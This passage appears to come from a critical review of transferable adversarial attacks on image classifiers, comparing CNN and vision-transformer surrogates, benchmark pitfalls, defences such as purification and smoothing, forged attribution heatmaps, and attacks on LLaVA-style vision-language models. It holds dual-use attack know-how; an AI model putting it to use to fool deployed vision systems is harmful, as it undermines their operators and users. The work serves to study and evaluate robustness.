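$$t_{ij}=a_i+b_j+s_{ij},$$

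where $a_i$ is how good a surrogate $i$ is in general, $b_j$ how easy $j$ is to fool in general, and $s_{ij}$ the similarity of the two models, which is the same in both directions. The difference between the directions is then

$$t_{ij}-t_{ji}=(a_i-b_i)-(a_j-b_j).$$

The similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so a difference in how well attacks transfer each way may give no information about the features the models share. The cosine between their gradients is also the same in both directions, so gradient alignment can't explain the difference by itself.

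Some results suggest that ViT-B/16 is simply a harder target than Inception-v3. In the TGR tests by Zhang and colleagues, MI-FGSM noise from Visformer fools Inception-v3 44.5% of the time and ViT-B/16 28.1%, while noise from PiT fools them 36.3% and 24.7% of the time. These gaps of 12 to 16 points don't come from attacks between a CNN and a plain ViT, but they go in the same direction. Errors on clean images don't fully explain the difference, because *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* uses only images that both models classify correctly and still reports transfer rates of 23.8% from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 and 44.0% in reverse.

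The asymmetry also shrinks as the attacks improve, from 46 points with GI-MI to 27 with AFA. This is partly a ceiling effect, because success on Inception-v3 can't rise much further. But most of the change comes from the harder direction, where AFA succeeds almost three times as often as GI-MI.

### How far the biases differ

An attack published in *Information Sciences* in 2023 disrupts the inductive biases that ViTs and CNNs share and suppresses those particular to ViTs. Suppressing the ViT-specific biases helps only if they are strong enough to hinder transfer. Wei and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the success of their attack combining PNA and PatchOut. Using transformers and hybrids as surrogates, it fooled other transformers 58.7% of the time and standard CNNs 42.6% of the time. They took this as a sign that the two families' biases differ less than one might suspect.

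One of their own baselines shows a clear difference, though. The translation-invariant attack assumes that shifting an image shifts the gradient by the same amount. The average gradient over many shifted copies, each moved back into place, is then the original gradient after a blur:

$$\sum_{s}w_s\,S_{-s}\big[\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(S_s x),y)\big]\approx W*\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(x),y).$$

Here $S_s$ shifts an image by $s$, the $w_s$ are the weights of the shifts, and $W$ is the blurring filter made up of those weights. Wei and colleagues applied this blur to I-FGSM on four transformer-type surrogates. Averaging their results for each group of targets gives these success rates (in %):

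| Targets | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with blurred gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Eight transformers and hybrids | 26.2 | 20.9 |
| Four standard CNNs | 14.2 | 20.8 |
| Three adversarially trained CNNs | 6.2 | 17.8 |

They attribute the poor results on transformers to the weaker translation invariance of ViTs. That would explain a bad approximation of the surrogate's gradient, but not a difference between targets, because the surrogates were the same for all three groups. The same change to the gradient made the noise less effective against transformers and more effective against CNNs, so the targets themselves must respond differently to smooth and fine noise. This experiment is some of the best evidence for a difference in inductive bias, because it changes one property of the attack and compares the effect on both families.

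The two readings are compatible if the families rely on different mixtures of features but share some. In the example with three features, following the CNN's gradient gives 31% of the white-box effect on the ViT, while attacking only the shared feature gives 55%. The two models would then look very different under a weak attack but similar under a strong one. The large gain of OPS over MI-FGSM on ViT, with the same ResNet-50 surrogate, is consistent with this explanation.

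### Strengthening the low frequencies

If the shared features are mostly broad patterns, an attacker should concentrate on low frequencies. The simplest test would be to split one attack's finished perturbation into low- and high-frequency parts, scale both to the same magnitude, and try each on CNNs and ViTs. The three attacks below instead change the frequencies during optimisation, and each also changes other things.

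The first is COGO (Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization), by Gao and colleagues. They argue that ViTs trained on the same data depend on similar low and middle frequencies, while their responses to high frequencies vary. COGO's forward pass adds Gaussian noise to the current image, rewrites the result as frequencies with a DCT and multiplies them by

$$1+\gamma\,E,$$

where $E$ is the normalised strength of each frequency in the image and $\gamma=1$ by default. If the strongest frequency has $E=1$, its strength doubles, while one with $E=0.01$ grows by only 1%. Because the broad patterns in photographs are usually the strongest, they grow the most. COGO then applies a mask borrowed from the frequency step of Zhu and colleagues' GNS attack, and converts the result back into an image.

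In the backward pass, COGO tries to suppress gradients that are particular to the surrogate. For designs such as Visformer, it compares pairs of channels in the query, key and value layer and shrinks those whose gradients largely duplicate each other. For DeiT, it scales the gradient of the distillation token by

$$c=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|G_{additional}\|_2}{\|G_{primary}\|_2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $G_{additional}$ the gradient of that token and $G_{primary}$ the gradient of the others. The ratio is never negative, so $c$ always lies between 0.5 and 1. It also rises with the ratio. If the distillation token's gradient is a quarter as large as the others, $c$ is 0.56, but if it's four times as large, $c$ is 0.98. The rule therefore suppresses this gradient least when it dominates. More fundamentally, COGO looks at only one model, and duplicate channels within a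 surrogate aren't necessarily features that other models lack.

These are the average success rates (in %) over the four surrogates that Gao and colleagues tested, with a budget of 8:

| Attack | Five other transformers | Four standard CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 50.5 | 28.7 |
| GNS with its frequency step | 71.8 | 53.5 |
| COGO | 79.0 | 57.0 |

According to Gao and colleagues, the frequency step of GNS strengthens high frequencies, the opposite of what COGO does. Yet GNS already achieves most of the improvement over MI-FGSM, especially on CNNs. Both attacks add random noise and vary the image in the frequency domain, which may matter more than which frequencies they favour.

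In the ablation, the forward step alone raised success on transformers from 46.6% to 72.6%, and the backward step alone raised it to 62.4%. But the forward step includes the noise and the mask, so its effect can't be attributed to the low frequencies. The tests of different values of $\gamma$, with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, should isolate the effect of the low frequencies. However, the results for $\gamma=0$ are identical to those for GNS, a rival attack, in all 13 columns, so they apparently come from GNS and not from COGO without the strengthening.

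The same tests seem to include two negative values of $\gamma$, which weaken the strongest frequencies. At $-0.1$, average success on the five other transformers was 72.1%, compared with 67.4% at $+0.1$ and 74.4% at $+1$. If this reading of the table is right, weakening these frequencies slightly works better than strengthening them slightly, which would be hard to reconcile with the idea that COGO succeeds by strengthening shared features.

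### Blurring the image during the attack

*TESSER* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) combines blurring with a weighting of tokens. At every iteration, the attack slightly blurs the perturbed image before the surrogate processes it, using a 3×3-pixel filter with a standard deviation of 0.5. By the chain rule, the gradient is blurred in the same way, so TESSER includes a mild version of the translation-invariant attack. The blur reduces the finest checkerboard pattern to about a third of its strength but hardly changes broad patterns.

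The other part is supposed to favour tokens that represent meaningful parts of the image. It treats the length of a token's vector as a measure of importance, rescales this to $\hat\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1, and multiplies the token's gradient by

$$s_i=\gamma_{base}+\lambda(1-\hat\alpha_i).$$

With $\gamma_{base}=0.5$ and, for example, $\lambda=0.5$, the most important token gets a factor of 0.5 and the least important one a factor of 1. The printed formula favours the unimportant tokens for any positive $\lambda$, which contradicts the paper's description. Either the formula is wrong or the results don't come from what the paper calls semantic alignment.

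TESSER also removes the attention gradient in deep blocks and weakens the gradient of whole components, as ATT does, which makes ATT the natural baseline. Averaged over the same four surrogates, with a budget of 16, the success rates (in %) are:

| Targets | ATT | TESSER |
|---|---|---|
| Seven other transformers | 80.4 | 85.0 |
| Four standard CNNs | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| Three adversarially trained CNNs | 43.8 | 53.6 |

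TESSER's published average success rate on transformers is 86.9%, but it includes the surrogate, which the attack fools every time. The averages for the other attacks exclude the surrogate. When the averages are calculated the same way, TESSER leads ATT by 4.6 points on transformers.

The lead grows to 6.8 points on standard CNNs and 9.7 on adversarially trained ones. Wei and colleagues found the same order for the translation-invariant attack, so the blur could well be responsible. Success also rises on transformers, which it didn't in their experiment, perhaps because TESSER's blur is weaker or because the token weights help. The main ablation doesn't settle this, because it varies which components receive the token weights but keeps the blur fixed.

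Guesmi and Shafique show that the blur reduces the high-frequency share of the noise. They measure this share at about 53–56% for ATT, 52–55% with the token weights alone, and 45–47% with the blur added. The share stays near half because the attack still updates each pixel with the sign of its gradient. They acknowledge that the link between gradient sensitivity and transfer lacks theoretical support.

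### Searching a generative model's latent space

*Latent Transfer Attack* (LTA; Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) optimises a compressed form of the image instead of its pixels. It uses the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The encoder compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. LTA changes the code to raise the surrogate's loss on the decoded image. Because the decoder has learned to produce natural-looking images, small changes to the code tend to appear as smooth changes in the picture.

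The attack runs for 150 steps. Each step averages the loss over four randomly resized and cropped copies, and after every ten steps LTA smooths the accumulated change to the code. These are the success rates (in %) for LTA and the strongest baseline on ViT-B/16, with three CNNs as surrogates:

| Surrogate | LTA | Strongest baseline |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.3 | 49.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.7 | 66.6 |
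| VGG-16 | 93.7 | 38.8 |

LTA's noise is more concentrated in low frequencies than any baseline's, and Shaar and colleagues conclude that smooth, coherent changes match features that CNNs and ViTs share. The results are compatible with that, but the noise also exceeds the budget of 16. LTA penalises noise over the budget rather than enforcing a hard limit, adding ten times the average excess to the loss, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If every pixel value exceeds the budget by 10 on the 255 scale, the penalty is only 0.39, whereas halving the probability of the correct label raises the surrogate's loss by 0.69.

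The reported image quality confirms that this happens. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is $20\log_{10}(255/r)$, where $r$ is the root-mean-square change in pixel values. If no value changes by more than 16, PSNR is at least 24.05 decibels. LTA's average with ResNet-50 is 22.26, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20, so at least some of the images exceed the limit. The table is therefore unfair to attacks that stay within the limit if it is read as a comparison at equal budgets. In a small study, eight participants judged 19.0% of LTA's images to be unmodified. The rates for two attacks on pixels were 19.2% and 11.5%, but DiffAttack, which also uses a generative model, reached 57.0%.

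The ablation doesn't separate the effect of frequency from that of size either. Without the penalty and the random copies, smoothing the latent change lowered average success from 96.8% to 82.0%. But smoothing also reduced the typical change from about 26 to 18, and smaller noise should transfer less well, so the drop isn't clear evidence against the idea that smoother noise transfers better. A useful control would rescale the smoothed noise to its original size.

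VGG-16 is the most puzzling surrogate. Shaar and colleagues attribute its success to simple, generic features that many networks share. If so, other attacks should benefit as well, but the baseline P2FA fools ViT-B/16 only 15.2% of the time with VGG-16, compared with 39.4% with ResNet-50. LTA may just produce larger noise on VGG-16, and comparing the PSNR for each surrogate would test this. OPS reaches 90.6% on ViT from ResNet-50 without a generative model, so transfer between CNNs and ViTs doesn't depend on one. Clipping LTA's finished images to the perturbation budget and retesting them would show how much of the 71.3% remains.

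## Measuring transfer, and transfer to defended and deployed models

Even when every image stays within the perturbation budget, a problem with the comparison or the target can make a success rate misleading. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues warn about weak baselines, outdated model weights, images that were never saved as image files, unequal computation, and comparisons between different kinds of attack.

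### Weak baselines and unequal computation

The benchmark lists 21 gradient-based attacks after VMI-FGSM, the variance-tuning attack. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 14 of them fool ViT less often than VMI-FGSM, which reaches 31.9%. However, VMI-FGSM computes 21 gradients per iteration and some of the 14 compute only one, so the proper baseline for those is MI-FGSM, at 14.5%. AdaMSI-FGM, which adapts the momentum and the step size, reaches 15.1%, and AI-FGTM, which replaces the sign function with a hyperbolic tangent, reaches only 13.2%. The shortfall against VMI-FGSM is therefore only partly a sign of unfair comparisons in the original papers, which is how Wang and colleagues interpret such results.

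Of the 15 image-transformation attacks listed after DEM, seven do worse than DEM on ViT. Four do worse even than DIM, which computes only one gradient per iteration, so a lack of computation can't explain their weaker results.

Some papers on transformation-based attacks used gradient-based attacks as baselines, which are often easier to beat. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing attacks of the same kind, then testing how well different kinds combine. This is a sensible way to judge whether a new idea improves on an old one. But measuring how exposed a model is requires comparing all kinds, since an attacker can choose any of them.

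### Model weights, image files and test images

Torchvision, a standard library of pretrained models, now offers newer ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation. Wang and colleagues recommend these weights because they are more robust, which makes the old ones easier targets. The new weights could also make ResNets worse surrogates, since augmentation generally reduced transfer in the experiments described earlier.

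Many studies also test the perturbed image with fractional pixel values. A PNG file stores whole numbers, so a pixel value of 123.2 becomes 123. Rounding changes each value by at most 0.5, which should matter little with a budget of 16. JPEG compression is more likely to weaken the attack because it discards fine patterns. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in which noise with a budget of 4 fooled the ResNet-50 it came from on every image, but on only 19.4% after compression at quality 20. Compression alone caused errors on 10.6% of clean images, so the noise added only about nine percentage points.

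The same study shows how much a rate can change even with the same attack code. It used the benchmark's published implementation, a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16, and got these success rates (in %) on a ViT-B:

| Attack | Benchmark | *Shared Vulnerabilities* |
|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 43.7 | 16.2 |
| BFA | 52.7 | 30.6 |
| AWT | 60.0 | 39.2 |
| MEF | 68.4 | 33.8 |
| OPS | 90.6 | 65.0 |

One difference is that Wang, Zheng and colleagues kept only images that every model in the comparison classified correctly before the attack. If a target misclassifies a share $e$ of the clean images, and all of these count as successes, removing them changes a success rate $r$ to

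$$\frac{r-e}{1-e}.$$

I-FGSM fools the benchmark's ViT 7.5% of the time, so $e$ is probably no higher than that. With $e=7.5\%$, MEF's rate would fall from 68.4% to 65.8%, still far above 33.8%. Different weights could explain much of the remaining gap. The formula may also understate the filter's effect. The models in the comparison include four adversarially trained classifiers, which tend to make more mistakes on clean images, so the images that all models get right are probably easy and therefore harder to attack.

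### Rankings that depend on the target

Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, tested 12 attacks on 18 models. Besides CNNs and transformers, these included spiking networks, whose neurons send discrete pulses, and dynamic networks, which adapt their computation to the image. The dynamic network was GFNet, which first looks at a shrunken copy of the image and then, if it is unsure, at full-resolution crops. These are some of the fooling rates (in %) with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16:

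| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT-B/16 | GFNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 40.9 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| Translation-invariant | 31.2 | 3.6 | 23.7 |
| DIM | 76.3 | 7.1 | 16.9 |
| SGM | 85.4 | 13.4 | 19.2 |
| LinBP | 91.5 | 9.5 | 17.5 |

LinBP, which ignores some of the surrogate's nonlinear layers in the backward pass, works best against VGG-16, while SGM works best against ViT-B/16 and the translation-invariant attack against GFNet. Any of the three could therefore appear to be the best attack, depending on which target is used in the evaluation.

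Attack settings also matter. In tests by Yu and colleagues, variance tuning had a slightly lower success rate on ViT-B/16 than plain momentum (MI-FGSM), 5.3% compared with 6.2%, whereas in the 2026 benchmark it more than doubles the rate. Yu and colleagues ran 40 iterations with a step size of 2, rather than the benchmark's ten with a step size of 1.6. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, their variance-tuning attack failed on about 5% of images even against the surrogate itself, while MI-FGSM never failed. Poorly matched settings may therefore explain variance tuning's weaker result.

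The self-ensemble, an attack designed for ViTs, can reduce transfer. In Yu and colleagues' results with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, adding it to PGD lowered the fooling rate from 14.0% to 9.6% on Swin and from 36.4% to 32.0% on the larger ViT-L/16. Yu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that both the self-ensemble and PNA, another attack designed for ViTs, improve transfer to every model.

Three stricter measures of transfer are success against the averaged output of all 18 models, the number of models that an image fools, and the share of images that fool all 18. DIM with a transformer surrogate scored highest on each measure. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, it fooled the averaged model 36.6% of the time and an average of 9.4 individual models, including the surrogate, but only 5.6% of its images fooled all 18.

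Yu and colleagues conclude from such results that earlier work overestimated transfer. That's fair for claims based only on CNNs, but fooling all 18 models is an extreme requirement. An attack that fooled each model independently on 90% of images would fool all 18 on only $0.9^{18}\approx15\%$ of them. An attacker usually needs to fool only one model.

### How to read a floor

The benchmark's success rate counts every wrong label, so a target that misclassifies many clean images has a high rate even without an attack. On the adversarially trained model, even I-FGSM scores 39.7%, and the lowest score of any untargeted attack is 38.4%. Attacks whose success rates differ greatly on other models all score about 40% on this one, which suggests that most of the 40% comes from mistakes the model already makes on clean images.

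*On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy, 2024) tested a similar model and also reported its accuracy on clean images. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 47.9% of clean images and 46.8% to 47.7% of attacked ones. By the benchmark's formula, the strongest of these attacks would have a success rate of 53.2%, although it lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

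If the clean error of the benchmark's adversarially trained model is estimated at 38.4%, the correction above lowers TGR's success rate on that model from 45.4% to about 11%, and OPS's from 60.9% to about 37%. TGR looks moderately successful before the correction, but the corrected rate means it fails about 89% of the time. Publishing each target's clean accuracy would replace this estimate with an exact value.

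Clean errors may also inflate the measured transfer to spiking networks. In tests by Yu and colleagues, PGD examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled a ResNet-50 10.2% of the time and a spiking version of ResNet-34 57.3% of the time. They attribute the higher rate to the fragility of spiking networks. However, they selected images that their seven surrogates classified correctly, and none of these was a spiking network, so the spiking ResNet-34 may have misclassified some of the images even without an attack.

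Clean images rarely get the attacker's chosen label, so a targeted attack's success rate has a floor near zero. In the benchmark's targeted tests, almost every attack scores between 0.0% and 0.3% on the adversarially trained model. OPS is the exception at 45.2%, although it reaches only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. Its rates on the other defences are also implausibly high and resemble untargeted rates. The benchmark probably counted any wrong label as a success when it tested OPS against the defences.

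### The ViT that every attack fools

In the ViT-EnsembleAttack paper, every method fools one adversarially trained ViT-B/16 between 97.4% and 98.0% of the time. The plain I-FGSM ensemble reaches 97.6% on this model but only 48% to 64% on the other seven transformers. Cao and colleagues don't explain this, but they report that all their models classified almost all the clean images correctly, so errors on clean images shouldn't be the cause.

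*Shared Vulnerabilities* includes an adversarially trained ViT-B from the same 2022 paper on training robust transformers. With a budget of 16, white-box PGD fooled it 95.2% of the time. PGD examples made on three other robust models fooled it 36.8% to 54.6% of the time, and OPS examples 60.6% to 75.2%. A weak transfer attack from ordinary ViTs seems very unlikely to beat a direct attack on the same kind of model.

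The most likely explanation is a fault in the test, such as incorrect preprocessing or damaged weights. The model still got 20 to 26 of 1,000 images right, while random guessing among 1,000 classes would average one. That fits a badly degraded classifier better than completely scrambled class labels. The evidence is indirect because the two papers may have used different versions of the model, but running the clean images through the exact test code would show whether the test was faulty.

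### Five defences

The benchmark's adversarially trained model was trained with a fast method that generates each training perturbation in a single step. HGD trains a denoiser to make the classifier's late-layer outputs for a perturbed image match those for the clean one. NRP trains a purifying network, without class labels, to remove perturbations that distort an image's features. DiffPure adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, but not so much that the image content is lost, and then uses a diffusion model to recover a clean image.

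Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the most common label has probability $p_A$ and no other label has a probability above $p_B$, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, for example, $R$ is about 1.16 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. But changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 16 on the 255 scale gives a perturbation of length 24.3. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover attacks with the usual budget.

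These are the benchmark's success rates (in %) on the defences. TGR, ATT and LL2S use a ViT surrogate, and the others use ResNet-50:

| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | Smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| TGR | 45.4 | 47.1 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 34.0 |
| ATT | 45.2 | 49.7 | 36.1 | 60.7 | 33.4 |
| LL2S | 44.5 | 70.7 | 40.8 | 75.2 | 57.4 |
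| DRA | 70.8 | 93.2 | 85.7 | 86.4 | 75.3 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 98.1 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

The three ViT attacks achieve little against adversarial training once the floor is subtracted. LL2S does much better than the other two against defences that clean the image, but it has no such advantage against adversarial training. DRA and OPS succeed against all five defences, and HGD barely weakens OPS. A defence that stops most ViT-based attacks may therefore still fail against a better attack made on a ResNet.

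DRA beats OPS against adversarial training and smoothing but does worse against the three defences that clean the image. DRA's fine-tuned surrogate may share something with robust classifiers, which would fit the earlier finding that robust surrogates work best against robust targets. The usual perturbation budget also favours the attacker, because it is often larger than the one used in adversarial training.

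Success on ordinary models is a poor guide to success on defended ones. ATA, which targets a ViT's attention and most sensitive embeddings, succeeds only 8.4% of the time against Swin but 87.8% of the time against the NRP defence. A weak attack's score also isn't always just the model's error rate on clean images. I-FGSM scores 42.3% against NRP, but dSVA scores only 15.3%, so most of I-FGSM's successes can't be images the model would misclassify without an attack.

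### Smaller budgets and genuine transfer

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a perturbation budget of 16 can degrade an image so much that models fail even if they share no weakness. They prefer to test with a budget of 4, or with a targeted attack at 16. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, OPS fooled their ViT-B 65.0% of the time in the usual test, but only 8.2% at a budget of 4. The targeted attack succeeded 10.6% of the time.

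The lower rates matter for barely visible noise, but they don't show that the higher rates were due to distortion alone, because a smaller perturbation has less effect even if it points in a direction that both models share. With a budget of 16, PGD on the same ResNet-50 fooled the ViT-B only 3.0% of the time, so noise of that size isn't enough by itself. Random noise of the same size as OPS's would be a better control.

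### When defences share a weakness

*Shared Vulnerabilities* tests whether breaking one defence also breaks others of the same type, and finds that this is only partly true for adversarially trained classifiers. With a perturbation budget of 4, PGD, a simple attack, transferred between four such models 5.8% of the time on average, about as often as the more sophisticated OPS (5.9%). Both rates are low, whereas PGD run directly on the models succeeded between 14.2% and 42.0% of the time.

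Training again mattered more than architecture. PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 0.4% of the time, and the reverse attack succeeded 5.6% of the time. To compare the models' sensitivities, Wang, Zheng and colleagues marked each pixel value by the sign of its gradient, or as zero if the gradient was tiny, and computed the cosine between the resulting maps. The cosine was near zero between ordinary and robust classifiers but consistently positive among robust ones.

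The results for purifiers are much more alarming at first sight. Here the attack averages the loss over $K=5$ random runs of a surrogate purifier $g_s$, followed by the classifier $f$:

$$\max_{x'}\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}\big(f(g_s(x';\omega_k)),y\big),$$

where $\omega_k$ is the randomness in one run. The surrogate is a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps. With a budget of 4, the attack fooled systems with eight other purifiers between 58.0% and 96.2% of the time. The published average of 80.4% includes the undefended classifier, and without it the average is 79.5%. Some of this is also a floor, since the purified systems misclassified 7.3% of clean images on average.

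The more serious limitation is that the surrogate and target used the same ResNet-50 classifier, with the same weights. This was a reasonable way for Wang, Zheng and colleagues to isolate the purifier. Their results show that keeping only the purifier secret offers little protection, but they don't show that an attacker who also lacks the classifier's weights would succeed 80% of the time.

The attack's success also depended heavily on the surrogate purifier. With a simple averaging filter as the surrogate, the attack fooled the DiffPure-defended system only 7.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% with the diffusion surrogate. DiffPure caused errors on 4.8% of clean images, so the averaging-filter attack was barely more effective than no attack.

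### Looking at an image several times

Some networks imitate the way human eyes move between several points of an image. Mukherjee and colleagues tested two of them, GFNet and FALcon. FALcon examines an image from many starting points and classifies the most promising crop. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate and a budget of 8, PGD left GFNet with 57.8% accuracy, compared with 31.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Under MI-FGSM, their accuracies were 48.6% and 20.2%.

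They also tested both systems against TGR, but their most informative experiment used PGD and MI-FGSM to test the effect of image size. GFNet shrinks the image to 96 by 96 pixels for its first pass, which averages out some of the noise. Shrinking the attacked images in the same way raised the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD from 31.5% to 46.0%, closing more than half of its gap with GFNet. When the attacker crafted the noise on already shrunken images, GFNet's accuracy fell from 57.8% to 34.4%. Much of GFNet's robustness therefore comes from a mismatch in resolution, which an attacker can remove.

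Mukherjee and colleagues also credit the repeated looks, but Yu and colleagues found that most attacks transferred better to GFNet as it took more steps. The later steps use full-resolution crops, which leave the noise intact. The translation-invariant attack's success on GFNet is also consistent with the idea that shrinking the image weakens the noise, because the attack's blurred gradients produce smoother noise, which shrinking should affect less.

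### Forged explanations

A defender might try to detect an attack by checking which parts of the image influenced the prediction. *Manipulating the Mind's Eye* (Zheng, Li and Liu, AAAI 2026) shows an example in which MI-FGSM produces a noisy heatmap that would look suspicious, while the paper's own attack, A-SAGE, produces a coherent one that seems to justify the wrong label. The heatmaps come from AttnLRP, which traces a prediction back through the network to give each patch a relevance score, so they don't show raw attention weights.

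A-SAGE minimises three terms together. One lowers the score of the correct class, and another spreads the surrogate's attention as evenly as possible. The third acts on the relevance scores $R$:

$$\operatorname{mean}_{\text{key patches}}R-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{background}}R$$

The key patches are those with the highest relevance in the clean image. Minimising this difference makes the real object seem unimportant and the background important.

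With CaiT-S as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, A-SAGE fooled ViT-B 79.4% of the time, ResNet-50 49.7% and DeiT-B more than 81.5%. Zheng, Li and Liu call this transfer exceptional, but CaiT is a strong surrogate even for simpler attacks. In the TGR tests described earlier, plain MI-FGSM on CaiT fooled ViT-B/16 70.9% of the time and DeiT-B 90.2%. The two tests used different images, so the comparison is rough.

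These success rates measure how often the model gives a wrong label, not how convincing its explanations are. The printed algorithm computes the relevance map for the correct class throughout the attack, but a defender would normally want the map for the label the model gave. Nothing in the objective directly makes that second map coherent. The examples show that an attacked image can have a plausible heatmap, but they don't show how often a heatmap check would fail. Measuring that would require a detector's error rates on many clean and attacked images, using maps from the hidden target rather than the surrogate.

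### Wrong answers from vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model, a ViT encoder turns the image into vectors, a projector adapts them for a language model, and the language model writes the answer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked versions of LLaVA that differed only in the encoder. One used the ordinary CLIP encoder, and the others used FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP, which are adversarially trained. These are the shares of questions (in %) that each version answered wrongly after an attack with a budget of 16:

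| Encoder in the surrogate | CLIP target | FARE target | TeCoA target | SimCLIP target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| FARE | 31.0 | 34.6 | 25.0 | 33.4 |
| TeCoA | 28.2 | 34.6 | 35.8 | 34.8 |
| SimCLIP | 29.8 | 32.6 | 23.8 | 33.2 |

Noise from the ordinary CLIP encoder almost never transferred to a robust encoder, but noise from a robust encoder worked nearly as well on CLIP as a direct attack. With a perturbation budget of 4, however, noise from robust encoders fooled the CLIP version only 0.8% to 2.4% of the time, while transfer among robust encoders ranged from 6.0% to 11.8%. A public robust encoder therefore seems to be the more dangerous surrogate for a deployed model with an ordinary encoder, but only when the perturbations are fairly large.

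Even the direct attacks failed on most questions. Quadrupling the budget raised the direct attack's success on the CLIP version only from 35.0% to 39.6%. One possible reason is that the language model can answer some questions from the wording alone, so even a ruined image wouldn't produce an error. Repeating the questions with a blank image would show how many the attack could affect.

All four versions also used the same projector and language model. An attacker targeting a commercial system would often know neither, and might not know the encoder, so these rates may not apply to such systems.

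The test counted wrong answers to ordinary questions about photographs. It didn't try to break the model's safeguards by getting it to produce something it was trained to refuse. Breaking a safeguard requires steering the answer towards particular content, which makes it more like a targeted attack, and targeted attacks on image classifiers transfer far less often than untargeted ones.
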